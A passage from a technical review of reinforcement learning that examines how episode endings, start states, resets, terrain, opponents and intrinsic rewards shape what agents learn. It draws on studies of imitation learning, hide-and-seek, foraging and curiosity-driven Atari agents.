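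### Constant rewards in imitation learning

The best evidence that an agent can learn from how episodes end comes from *adversarial imitation learning*. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to estimate the probability D that a move came from an expert's recordings rather than from the agent, and the agent's reward increases with D. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

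In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested what an agent learns when the discriminator's output carries no information. They fixed that output, D, at 0.5 for every move, which gave a constant reward of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly.

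That score alone does not show that the robot learned to hop forward. The experimenters used Hopper's own reward for scoring, and it includes a bonus for every step without a fall. In the standard version, the bonus is 1 per step and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still would also score about 1,000. The control is still good evidence that the robot can learn to stay up from a constant reward.

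Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tried constant positive and constant negative rewards in five grid worlds. The table gives the percentage of successes in 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. Every episode also had a time limit.

| Task | What ends an episode early | Constant +0.69 | Constant −0.69 |
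|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 0 | 100 |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal, which is behind a locked door | 0 | 25 |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, though only the red one counts as success | 0 | 38 |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, though success requires opening the red one first | 0 | 0 |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0 | 65 |

The agents never completed a task with the positive reward. With the negative one, they always reached the goal in the empty room, because nothing else would stop the penalty before the time limit. DoorKey gives them the same incentive, but they have to get through the locked door before they can discover that reaching the goal ends the episode. In the other three tasks, ending the episode the wrong way also stops the penalty. In GoToDoor, for example, Jena and colleagues explain that the agent goes to the nearest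 door, which is red a quarter of the time. (Their text gives the success rate there as 25 per cent, not 38.) The five tasks differ in layout as well as in their endings, so the table is weaker evidence than a comparison within one task.

Even when the reward distinguishes right moves from wrong ones, an agent can earn more by avoiding the end of the episode. Jena and colleagues consider a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each expert move and nothing for any other. An agent can follow the expert until one step before the goal, then alternate between wrong moves and right ones forever. This earns more than finishing the task if the discount factor γ satisfies γ > 1 − γ², which means γ above about 0.618. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports similar behaviour in *Lunar Lander*, where the task is to land a spacecraft between two flags. An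 agent trained by a standard imitation method landed from some starting conditions but hovered at the goal from others.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to also learn a reward for the absorbing state, so that an ending is worth more if the expert's episodes end that way. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested this remedy in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ended early if the agent failed. Four of these were locomotion tasks, including Hopper, and in the fifth a robot hand had to avoid dropping a pen. When endings had an implicit reward of zero, the always-positive formula did much better than the alternatives on these five tasks. This advantage disappeared when the agents learned a reward for the absorbing state. Orsini and colleagues conclude that the sign of the reward, rather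 than imitation of the expert, had driven much of the learning. Their discriminators were trained, so the study does not replicate the constant-reward control, but it finds the same bias in several locomotion tasks.

The remedy is limited because it treats every ending as the same absorbing state. In Jena and colleagues' GoToDoor task, where opening the wrong door also ends the episode, agents trained this way succeeded only 26 per cent of the time. Agents trained with the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

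A learner can learn to prefer long episodes even when every reward is zero. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on fixed sets of recorded experience, after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On Hopper, the resulting policies often did significantly better than the policy that produced the recordings, and they kept the robot upright for longer.

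They attribute this result to both the learning algorithm and the recorded data. Algorithms that learn from recorded experience are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences the recordings do not cover. In one of their grid worlds, the recordings stopped when an agent touched lava and continued when it reached the goal. A pessimistic learner therefore favoured the longer recordings, which led to the goal, and learned the same successful policy from all three wrong rewards. With a reward of zero everywhere, a learner without this pessimism would have had no preference, so the endings mattered here because of how pessimistic algorithms treat missing data.

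### Starting near the goal

In the eleven-state corridor where every left move leads back to state 0, random play from state 0 succeeds in only one of 1,024 ten-move episodes on average. If the designer starts the agent in state 9 instead, it succeeds half the time, so its first success takes two episodes on average. Once it has learned to go right in state 9, the designer starts it in state 8, where it again needs only one lucky move. If the designer continues back to state 0, the agent learns the whole route in about 20 episodes. The reward and the transitions stay the same. The agent learns faster because it needs one lucky move at each of ten starting points, rather than ten in a row, and it can remember what it learned at each one.

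The idea is an old one. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, describes an early version by Asada and colleagues called "learning from easy missions". Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to find the starts automatically:

1. Begin with a single state in which the task is complete.
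2. Take up to 50 random actions from it, and use the states along the way as new starts.
3. Train the agent from these starts, and keep those from which it succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time.
4. Take random actions from the starts that remain to find more distant ones, add some earlier starts so that the agent does not forget them, and repeat.

The method uses random actions because closeness in space can be misleading. A small change to the joint angles of a robot arm might put the hand inside another object, whereas any state the arm reaches by moving is physically possible.

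Florensa and colleagues tested the reverse curriculum on a simulated arm with seven joints. In one task the arm had to slide a ring down a peg, and in another it had to insert a key into a lock and turn it. Agents were rewarded only for success. When training episodes started anywhere in a wide area around the goal, agents succeeded about 10 per cent of the time with the ring and 2 per cent with the key. These agents succeeded reliably only from very close starts, such as those with the ring already on the peg, which made up about 14 per cent of the test starts for that task. With the reverse curriculum, agents also learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts.

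Both groups used the same learning algorithm and reward, and the experimenters tested them from the same wide set of starts. The difference therefore came from where the training episodes began. Shaping the reward with a penalty for distance from the goal made little difference to the results on the ring task and considerably worsened them on the key task, in which the arm has to turn the key one way, push it forward and turn it back.

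The method assumes that the designer can put the agent in any state, which is usually possible only in a simulator. It also assumes that random actions can lead from the goal to every start and back again. The return-to-start corridor meets this second condition, but the method still does not work well there, because a left move from state 10 takes the agent straight to state 0. Random actions from the goal therefore mostly produce starts at the far end of the corridor and seldom produce state 9. The designer in the example needed to know the layout to choose states 9, 8 and so on. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) add in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that the generated starts may be a biased sample, so the agent may overfit to them or the starts may spread outwards too slowly.

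### Learning without resets

A reset returns the agent to a starting state, whatever state it is in. Most experiments have resets, but a household robot would often have to do without them. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues trained agents in one long run without resets, with a reward of 100 each time they completed a task. In four of the five tasks, the agent moved about a small grid and saw only the squares around it. Depending on the task, it had to pick up an axe and catch a deer, find food while avoiding predators, gather ingredients for a salad, or make an axe from wood and metal carried by other workers. In the fifth, it collected food in a continuous space.

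The agents often got stuck in corners or in areas without resources. In the salad task, agents trained without resets solved none of the test problems, while those trained with resets solved 12 per cent. Returning to the start makes the return-to-start corridor hard, but in the salad task it moves the agent out of places where it would learn nothing.

Co-Reyes and colleagues then made the training environments easier without changing the reward, a method they call *environment shaping*. In the hunting task, they added deer that walked towards the agent. The task became harder as the agent ate these deer, because only the ones that ran away were left. In other tasks, food or ingredients appeared closer to the agent early on, or the workers moved towards it.

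The experimenters compared this with two kinds of shaped reward. *Distance-based* shaping subtracted 0.01 per step for each unit of distance to the next subgoal, and added 1 when the agent picked up a resource it needed. *One-time* shaping added 1 for the first contact with a resource and subtracted 100 for dropping it. The experimenters trained ten agents for each condition and tested every agent in the original environment, on 100 new problems per task.

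Agents trained with environment shaping did better than those trained with shaped rewards in all five tasks, most clearly in hunting and axe-making. The shaped rewards biased the agents' behaviour. In a hunting problem, an agent with distance-based reward shaping walked up to the axe and then to the deer but did not interact with either. Another agent, with one-time reward shaping, picked up the axe and stood still for the rest of the episode. In an axe-making problem, an agent with one-time reward shaping kept dropping the metal and picking it up again until time ran out.

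This favours environment shaping over these two rewards, but not over reward shaping in general, because neither reward had the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Environment shaping also requires knowledge of the task, since the designer has to know that tame deer would help. Its advantage is that a mistake in the training environment does not change what the agent is rewarded for.

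Co-Reyes and colleagues explain the benefit with a rough calculation. Suppose a task has k stages, each requiring H correct moves, with A possible actions at each move. An agent moving at random needs about A^(kH) attempts to complete the task. If the environment lets it learn one stage at a time, it needs about k·A^H. With four actions and three stages of three moves each, this is 192 attempts instead of 262,144. The measured effect in the axe-making task was much smaller. A random policy took 908 steps on average to get its first reward in the original environment and 407 in the shaped one, with large variation in both. But these figures cover only the first reward, and the agent continues to benefit from the easier environment as it learns.

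Random changes in the environment can also make up for a lack of resets. When other objects moved at random, agents without resets solved 70 per cent of test problems, compared with none in the static version. With both random movement and resets, they solved 95 per cent. The movement brings the agent into new situations even when the agent itself does nothing useful. However, results were worse with a movement probability of 0.5 than with 0.1.

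### Aids that come with the benchmark

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, argue that environment shaping is the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning for robots. The term covers changes to starts, resets and episode endings, as well as to the reward, the robot's observations and the form of its actions. They note that practitioners mostly leave the learning algorithm at its default settings and adjust the environment instead. Standard benchmarks already include many such adjustments, so an algorithm's success on them depends partly on this earlier shaping.

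To measure this, Park and colleagues removed one aid at a time from three simulated robot tasks, then evaluated every policy in an environment without the aids. AllegroHand is a robot hand that manipulates an object, Humanoid is a two-legged robot and Anymal is a four-legged one. The table shows the results for endings and starts, with higher scores being better.

| Training condition | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
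|---|---|---|---|
| All aids | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| No early ending after a failure | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Only one starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

A training aid that is essential in one environment can be useless in another. Early endings were essential for the hand and important for the humanoid, but Anymal did slightly better without them. The Anymal result does not support Park and colleagues' statement that early endings significantly improved training in all three tasks. Anymal also did slightly better with a single start, but its score fell to −2,789 without the shaped reward.

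The aids also depend on each other. When Park and colleagues searched for the best design by changing one type of aid at a time, the search could get stuck at a combination that no single change would improve. They also tested Eureka, a method in which a language model (here GPT-4) writes designs as code and revises them after seeing the results, and it did worse when it designed several aids together. On the Anymal task, its designs for the reward, the observations or the actions alone scored between 0.967 and 0.986, about the same as the human design at 0.973. When it designed the reward and the observations together, the score fell to 0.196, and when it designed all three, it produced no working code. These results are from a single task in 2024, and the test did not cover starts or endings.

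In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Liu and David (2026) automate the choice of training environments in another way. They start from the hardest version of a task and generate variants with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and selects among the results. The variants then form a curriculum from easy to hard. In their example, a fire engine crosses a burning forest on a small grid, and one change turns a burning tile into a road, which can open another route to the goal. Liu and David report that the curriculum improved learning, and that some environments were insufficient for training alone but effective together. An expert still has to specify the original environment, the permitted changes and the measures of difficulty. Replacing a burning tile also removes both a possible episode ending and a penalty of 1, so the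 method does not separate the effect of the environment from that of the reward.

### Taking the aids away

An agent that succeeds only with help has learned an easier task than the one its designer intended. Florensa, Co-Reyes, Park and their colleagues all checked for this by evaluating agents under the original conditions, and the agents still succeeded in many of the tasks. In one of Co-Reyes and colleagues' hunting problems, for instance, an agent trained with resources close by used an axe and a deer on opposite sides of the grid, even though it could never see both at once. Another agent missed a deer that moved away at the last moment, then tried again and caught it.

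These tests use agents that have stopped learning. If training continues after the designer removes an aid, the result should depend on what the aid was for. An agent that learned the ring task from easy starts still receives a reward for placing the ring, so further training reinforces that behaviour. A robot that learned to balance from a constant reward will stay upright for a while after episodes stop ending when it falls. But standing and lying on the ground now earn the same reward, so further training would not correct the policy if it drifted towards falling.

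## Behaviour the reward does not mention: terrain, opponents and food

Suppose the near door of the ten-cell maze is locked and the key lies in A4, where the agent picks it up by entering the cell. The only reward is still 1 for entering B1. Under the best policy, the agent now walks past the door, picks up the key in A4 and returns to unlock the door, reaching B1 in seven steps. The route through the far door needs no key but takes nine. With γ = 0.9 the two routes are worth about 0.53 and 0.43, so a competent learner will fetch the key, although picking it up earns no reward. If the near door is unlocked, the agent turns south at A3 without fetching the key. If the door is locked and the key lies in A5 instead, the route using the key also takes nine steps, so it is no better than using the far door.

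An indirect reward is generally given for an outcome, and the environment makes some behaviour that is not itself rewarded part of the best way to reach that outcome. The agent learns this behaviour because it leads to more reward. An agent that never comes across the behaviour may fail to learn it, however useful it would be. Some behaviours help under many different rewards, and there are theorems about when this happens.

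### Jumping, crouching and turning

Designers of simulated walking robots often tune the reward in detail, and a slight change to it can produce a strange gait. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) used a simpler reward and more varied terrain. They trained three bodies: a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane, a four-legged body and a humanoid. A program built a new course for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, hills, walls to walk round, and platforms to jump onto or duck under. They rewarded mainly forward speed and trained with a version of PPO that ran on many machines at once.

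The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as its body, jump across gaps and crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned to turn left or right at walls, and to distinguish obstacles it could climb from those it had to walk round. Heess and colleagues kept the reward for each body the same on every terrain, so differences in the terrain explain why a given body learned to jump on one course and turn on another.

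The reward did include other terms. For the walker it was

r = 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10·[h < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖²,

where v is forward speed, n measures how upright the torso is, h is the height of the torso above the feet, the bracket is 1 if h is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and u is the effort at the joints. An upright posture was therefore partly the designers' choice. Crouching was not, because a walker that lowers its torso by 0.4 from the preferred height of 1.2 loses 0.4 on every step. It crouches anyway because moving forward at a speed of 1 earns 10 per step, and a low platform stops a walker that stays upright. Similarly, the humanoid lost reward for straying from the centre of the track but still learned to weave between walls.

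Two further comparisons varied only the training terrain. A walker that trains only on very tall hurdles would almost never clear one by chance, so Heess and colleagues tested whether the order of the hurdles matters. One walker trained on courses that mixed low and high hurdles at random, and another on courses where the hurdles gradually got taller. The second walker improved faster on test courses of both kinds, much as agents learn faster when early episodes start close to the goal.

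Heess and colleagues also compared training on hurdles with training on flat ground. They tested the resulting policies with changes in friction, rubble, slopes and joint strength, none of which the agents could observe directly. Training on hurdles gave a clear advantage in some of these tests. Both comparisons used representative policies, so they give little idea of how much the effects vary between training runs.

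The terrain had a less predictable effect on the humanoid, which has 21 powered joints and many more ways to move. Its gait varied widely between runs with identical settings, and the results were sensitive to the algorithm, the exploration strategy, the reward, the rule for ending episodes and the network's initial weights. Heess and colleagues do not claim that a varied environment is sufficient, which is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that training a humanoid also relied heavily on ending episodes early.

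### Hiders, seekers and what they do with boxes

An opponent can learn, unlike a hurdle, which stays the same however well the agent jumps. In hide-and-seek, the other team is part of an agent's environment, so the agent faces a new task whenever that team improves. Such a sequence of tasks is called an *autocurriculum*.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, studied hide-and-seek in a simulated world with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. On each step, the hiders received 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for going too far outside the play area. For the first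 40 per cent of each 240-step episode, the seekers could not move and nobody received the reward for hiding or seeking.

No term of this reward mentions boxes or ramps. The agents trained by playing against each other, and six strategies appeared in turn:

| Stage | Strategy | Episodes so far (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase, hiders run away | 0 |
| 2 | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | 25 |
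| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelter | 100 |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | 110 |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building the shelter | Later |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth is possible because the simulation lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box can hold on to it and move it from above. If agents could push themselves along only while touching the ground, a locked ramp would not help the seekers in this way, and the hiders would have no reason to lock every box.

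The learner also had to be large and have a lot of experience. The standard version, with 1.6 million parameters, took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage. It trained on batches of 64,000 short stretches of play, and training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. During training, the network that estimated values received information about the whole world, including what the agents could not see. When Baker and colleagues hid this extra information, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got beyond using ramps. These experiments changed only the learner, so the game alone does not guarantee the later strategies.

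Another set of experiments kept the reward and the batch size the same and varied the world:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
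| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

With walls, the agents went through six stages, both when team sizes varied and when each team had one agent. Without walls, they went through four stages when team sizes varied and two when each team had one agent. In most of the worlds with only two stages, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields. Baker and colleagues attribute the drop in stages to reduced randomness. However, removing the walls also takes away something to build against, and the table is not enough to separate these two effects.

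A clearer case comes from a variant in which hiders also received a reward for eating food while all of them were hidden. The food appeared at random within a square in the middle of the arena, and moved each time a hider ate it. To eat safely, the hiders needed a fort large enough to enclose the whole square. They learned to build one after about 15 billion steps of experience when the side of the square was a sixth of the arena's, and after about 45 billion when it was a fifth. When it was a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The reward was the same each time, so the size of the square determined whether they built the large fort. The result does not show whether the largest fort was impossible to build with the eight boxes available or just too hard to discover.

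It is easier to use the mechanism to explain such behaviour than to predict it. In another variant, seekers were rewarded for collecting food and hiders were penalised by the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to wall off the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move and boxed them in, which protected all the food with far fewer boxes.

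It is also unclear how general these skills are. Baker and colleagues gave trained agents five new tasks in similar surroundings and let them continue to learn. On three tasks, they did slightly better than untrained agents and agents previously trained to seek novelty. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than untrained agents, although they had spent much of their training building shelters. Behaviour that looks purposeful in the game that produced it can therefore be hard to use for another purpose. Baker and colleagues also thought this world was unlikely to produce more than the six strategies.

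### Foragers that see only each other

In hide-and-seek, the two teams receive opposite rewards. A series of studies on foraging shows that agents can also affect one another's behaviour when each agent's reward depends only on its own success.

The series began with *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned* (2023), which studies a single blind forager. At each step the forager either continues straight ahead or turns in a random direction, and its only input is the number of steps since its last turn. This is enough to reproduce a walk with any distribution of step lengths. Two well-known candidates for efficient search are *Lévy walks*, which mix many short stretches with a few very long ones, and *bi-exponential walks*, which combine a short typical length with a long one. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Active Matter* (2025) reports that the learned strategies were more efficient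 than either.

The learned walk also reflected how long targets take to refill. After a forager finds a target, it stays empty for τ steps. The trained forager mostly went straight on but was more likely to turn after about τ steps. It was rewarded only for finding targets and was not given the refill time.

*Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026) extends this to 50 foragers that learn separately and get information about each other only by sight. They move among 100 invisible targets in a square 50 steps wide, whose opposite edges join. Each forager receives a reward of 1 for every target it collects, and nothing for being near the others. It can see other foragers in a 45-degree cone ahead of it, within a set distance called the *visual range*. A forager that finds a target is marked as successful for a fixed number of steps, and the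 others can tell whether their view contains no foragers, only unmarked ones, or at least one marked one. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 5,000 steps, with the targets scattered again for each episode.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues call a rule cooperative if a target is empty only for the forager that took it, so others can still use it. They examined the policies learned under this rule with τ = 4 and marks that lasted nine steps. At short visual ranges, a forager with nobody in view searched like the blind one, and foragers collected about as much as a blind forager would alone. At a visual range of 6, the amount collected jumped. The foragers now turned at almost every step, which kept them in the same area, until a marked forager came into view, and then they went straight towards it.

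This change also made the foragers cluster. For groups of 25 foragers, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues divided the average distance from each forager to its nearest neighbour by the distance expected if they were scattered at random. The ratio was close to 1 well below the threshold and fell below 1 above it. Just before the threshold it rose above 1, so the foragers were unusually spread out. At those ranges they often saw unsuccessful neighbours and usually responded by turning.

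Near the threshold, the same trained policies could lead to either outcome, depending on where the foragers started. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues stopped the learning and restarted the foragers from 8,000 random arrangements. Some groups clustered and others stayed dispersed. The switch became sharper in larger groups but always took place over a small range of distances, so the researchers call it a crossover rather than a phase transition.

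### Why the foragers switch

The explanation that Muñoz-Gil and colleagues offer compares how long the two strategies take to find a target, the *mean first-passage time*. Let ρ be the number of targets per unit of area and r the distance at which a forager collects one. A forager that walks straight sweeps an area of about 2r with each step, so it meets a target after about 1/(2rρ) steps on average. With 100 targets and r = 0.5, this is 25 steps. Allowing for the time a target stays empty, the individual strategy takes about

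T_s = (1/(2rρ)) · (1 − 0.64r/τ).

In the simplified collective strategy, the forager wanders at random until it is within a distance λ of a target and then goes straight. This takes about

T_c = (2/(πρ)) · [ln(τ/λ) + ℓ/λ].

The quantity ℓ stands for everything that can make the straight run fail. The forager may be facing the wrong way, for instance, or the marked neighbour may have moved away from its target. The two times are equal when

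ln(τ/λ) + ℓ/λ = (π/4r) · (1 − 0.64r/τ).

Below this value of λ the individual strategy is faster, and above it the collective one is. Both times are inversely proportional to ρ, so the density of targets cancels out. In the simulations, though, the threshold was higher when there were more targets. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues reproduce this by setting ℓ to 5 for the lower density and 8 for the higher one, so the formula can fit the effect of density but does not predict it.

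If λ is the visual range, τ = 4 and ℓ = 8, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.9, compared with 6 in the simulations with 50 foragers. The model assumes that λ is small compared with the space around each target. With 100 targets, that space has a radius of only about 2.8, less than half the visual range at which the foragers switched. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not strictly meet this condition, and they present the model as a way to identify a mechanism rather than predict the exact threshold. They leave the derivation of λ and ℓ for later work.

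These experiments all used the same reward and learning algorithm, but not every change was to the environment. The number of targets, how long they stay empty and for whom are properties of the environment. More targets raise the threshold, because searching alone remains worthwhile for longer. The threshold is also higher under the competitive rule, where an empty target is empty for everybody. A forager that follows a nearby neighbour then arrives before the target has refilled, whereas a more distant target may have refilled by the time the forager gets there. In the model, a longer refill time also raises the threshold, from about 4.0 for τ = 2 to 6.9 for τ = 10 when ℓ is 8.

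With τ = 4, foragers that see eight steps ahead cluster, while those that see only three steps ahead search separately in the same environment. Clustering therefore depends on both the environment and how far the foragers can see.

How long the marks last is harder to classify, since it determines what foragers can learn from each other. Longer-lasting marks are visible more often but indicate a nearby target less reliably. With 50 foragers, they made efficiency jump at shorter visual ranges. With 25 foragers and τ = 2, they hardly changed the range at which clustering began. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues attribute the second result to the average spacing of the targets, which was the same in every run.

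### Exploring in order to earn more later

Agents can also explore without being rewarded for it. The algorithms in earlier sections explored because their designers built in random actions or a bonus for novelty, but an agent may have a reason to explore without either.

Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5. A second machine either pays 1 on every play or never pays, and the agent knows only that the chance of the first case is 0.4. An agent that can play only once should choose the first machine, because the second is worth 0.4 on average. If it can play ten times, choosing the first machine every time earns 5. Trying the second once and then staying with the better machine earns 0.4 + 9 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 6.7 on average. The first try earns 0.1 less on average than the first machine would, but what the agent learns adds an average of 1.8 over the other nine plays, provided that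 the machines stay the same and the agent remembers the result.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested this with agents that had no bonus for exploring. In one task, the agent chose among three slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. In the other, it crossed a small grid with holes, and reaching the goal in t steps gave a reward of 1/t. After each episode, a new version of the task replaced the old one with probability 1/n, so each version lasted n episodes on average. The agents learned with DQN, using a language model with 3 billion parameters to estimate the value of each action. Their memory, measured in tokens, was the recent actions, observations and rewards that the model could read.

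In the table, a random agent scores 0 and an agent that knows the solution scores 1. The first row is the standard setting, and each other row changes one thing about it.

| Setting | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| n = 30, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| n = 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| n = 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| n = 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
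| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | – |

Rentschler and Roberts vary the environment by changing n and the learner by changing its memory. They conclude that exploration requires both recurring tasks and memory. But their scores measure how much the agent benefits from what it learns, not how much it explores. At n = 1, information about one version of the slot machines is useless for the next, so no strategy can do better than chance on average. Thompson sampling, a standard method that does explore, also scored about zero there. An agent without enough memory could also explore and then forget what it had found.

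Where the agents went in the grid is more direct evidence. In the first three episodes they spent 9.1 per cent of their time in holes and never reached the goal. From the eighth episode on, they spent 0.2 per cent in holes and 2.1 per cent at the goal. This suggests that they used early experience to improve later choices. The data don't clearly show broad exploration at the start, because the agents spent 85 per cent of the first three episodes in two cells. These figures come from ten trials in one grid. Rentschler and Roberts also report that some agents never found the goal and wasted time walking into walls.

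A further test set the discount factor between episodes to zero, so that reward in later episodes no longer counted in training. In the grid, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. With the slot machines, the score did not fall appreciably, and the agents still varied their choices at first. The argument about sacrificing 0.1 for later gains cannot explain this early variation, because the agents had no incentive to make the sacrifice.

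Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the language model's estimates vary irregularly with the contents of its memory. An agent that picks the highest estimate would then behave somewhat like Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible value for each option and chooses the option with the highest value. They have no theoretical proof of this. If they are right, some of the exploration comes from the learner rather than from the recurring task.

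The agents were "greedy" in that their objective contained no bonus for exploration, but they still learned from random exploration. Rentschler and Roberts trained them on recordings of uniformly random actions and filled their memories with random play before each test.

### Remembering where the food was

More recent open-ended environments combine many of these pressures. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a 96 by 96 grid in which an agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when it is tired, and avoid predators. As it eats the cows in one area, they run out, so it has to leave and may need to come back. Each episode has a new layout.

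The reward on each step depends only on the agent's health, food, water and energy:

r = 0.1 · [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(water − 5) + sign(energy − 5)].

The agent receives 0.5 if all four are above 5, and 0.3 if one is below 5. The reward has no term for exploring, remembering places or keeping away from predators. The agents trained for 3 billion steps using PPO and a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They were *model-free*, meaning they had no separate component for predicting the results of possible actions and planning with those predictions.

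Early in training, agents mostly stayed near their starting point. Later they learned to explore a new arena in widening loops, then return directly to places where they had found food. Among these places, they tended to prefer those they had visited more recently, where they had seen more cows and fewer predators, and where they had eaten less often.

To test the role of memory, Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that had no memory. These agents often got trapped in local loops and survived for much less time. The environment and the reward were the same, so the difference came from the learner. The researchers also changed the environment so that agents could not injure predators. Movement and survival stayed similar, which suggests that the agents had mainly learned to evade predators rather than fight them.

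Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the behaviour as planning-like. As part of their evidence, they show that a simple statistical model could use the network's internal state to estimate the agent's position, relative to its starting point, 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. They claim that this structure emerges without an explicit model of the world. However, the standard agents were also trained to predict their own position. When the experimenters removed this objective, the position estimates became no better than chance and the agents did worse in large arenas, though their movement patterns changed little. The designers had therefore trained the agents directly to keep track of their position, but had given them no objective for returning to food.

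An internal state that predicts the agent's future position could reflect planning or a learned habit of returning by a certain route. Blocking the usual route to a food patch after training would be a stronger test of planning, especially if the agent could see the block before reaching it. Training agents with cows that never run out would test the environment's role. If returning is useful because food runs out, these agents should settle beside the first good patch they find, as long as water is close and predators stay away.

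## Learning without a task reward: curiosity, predictability and control

The agents in ForageWorld were rewarded for being fed, watered and rested, but not for exploring. Other agents train with no task reward at all. They learn from an intrinsic reward, whose formula has no term for food, balls or enemies. If such an agent learns to keep a ball in play, the reward alone cannot explain why, because the same reward would have led to different behaviour in another environment. Researchers have built intrinsic rewards from the agent's prediction errors, the familiarity of its surroundings, and its control over what happens next.

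### Curiosity

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for wrong predictions. Each agent had a *forward model*, a network that predicts what will follow from the present screen and the chosen action. The reward was the size of the model's error:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖².

Here x is the present screen, a is the action and x′ is the next screen. The function φ turns a screen into a shorter list of numbers, its *features*, and f is the model's prediction of the next screen's features. The model trains on everything the agent sees, so a transition brings less reward each time it recurs.

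How well agents do depends a good deal on the choice of φ. When the model predicted raw pixels, agents did badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. They did much better with *random features*, which come from a network with fixed random weights, and with *inverse-dynamics features*, which come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from two successive screens. Inverse-dynamics features therefore tend to represent what the agent's actions affect.

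The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two mazes. In the main experiments, the agents trained with PPO and received neither the game score nor a signal that an episode had ended. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal because an ending can act as a reward, as it did for the robots that learned to stay upright from a constant reward. Without the signal, losing a life was an ordinary transition, but the agents learned to avoid it. Death sends the player back to the beginning of the game, which the forward model already predicts well, so the agent receives little reward there.

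The experimenters used the score only to measure results. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70 per cent. A caption in the same paper gives 71 and 67 per cent for most of the training period. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot began to walk.

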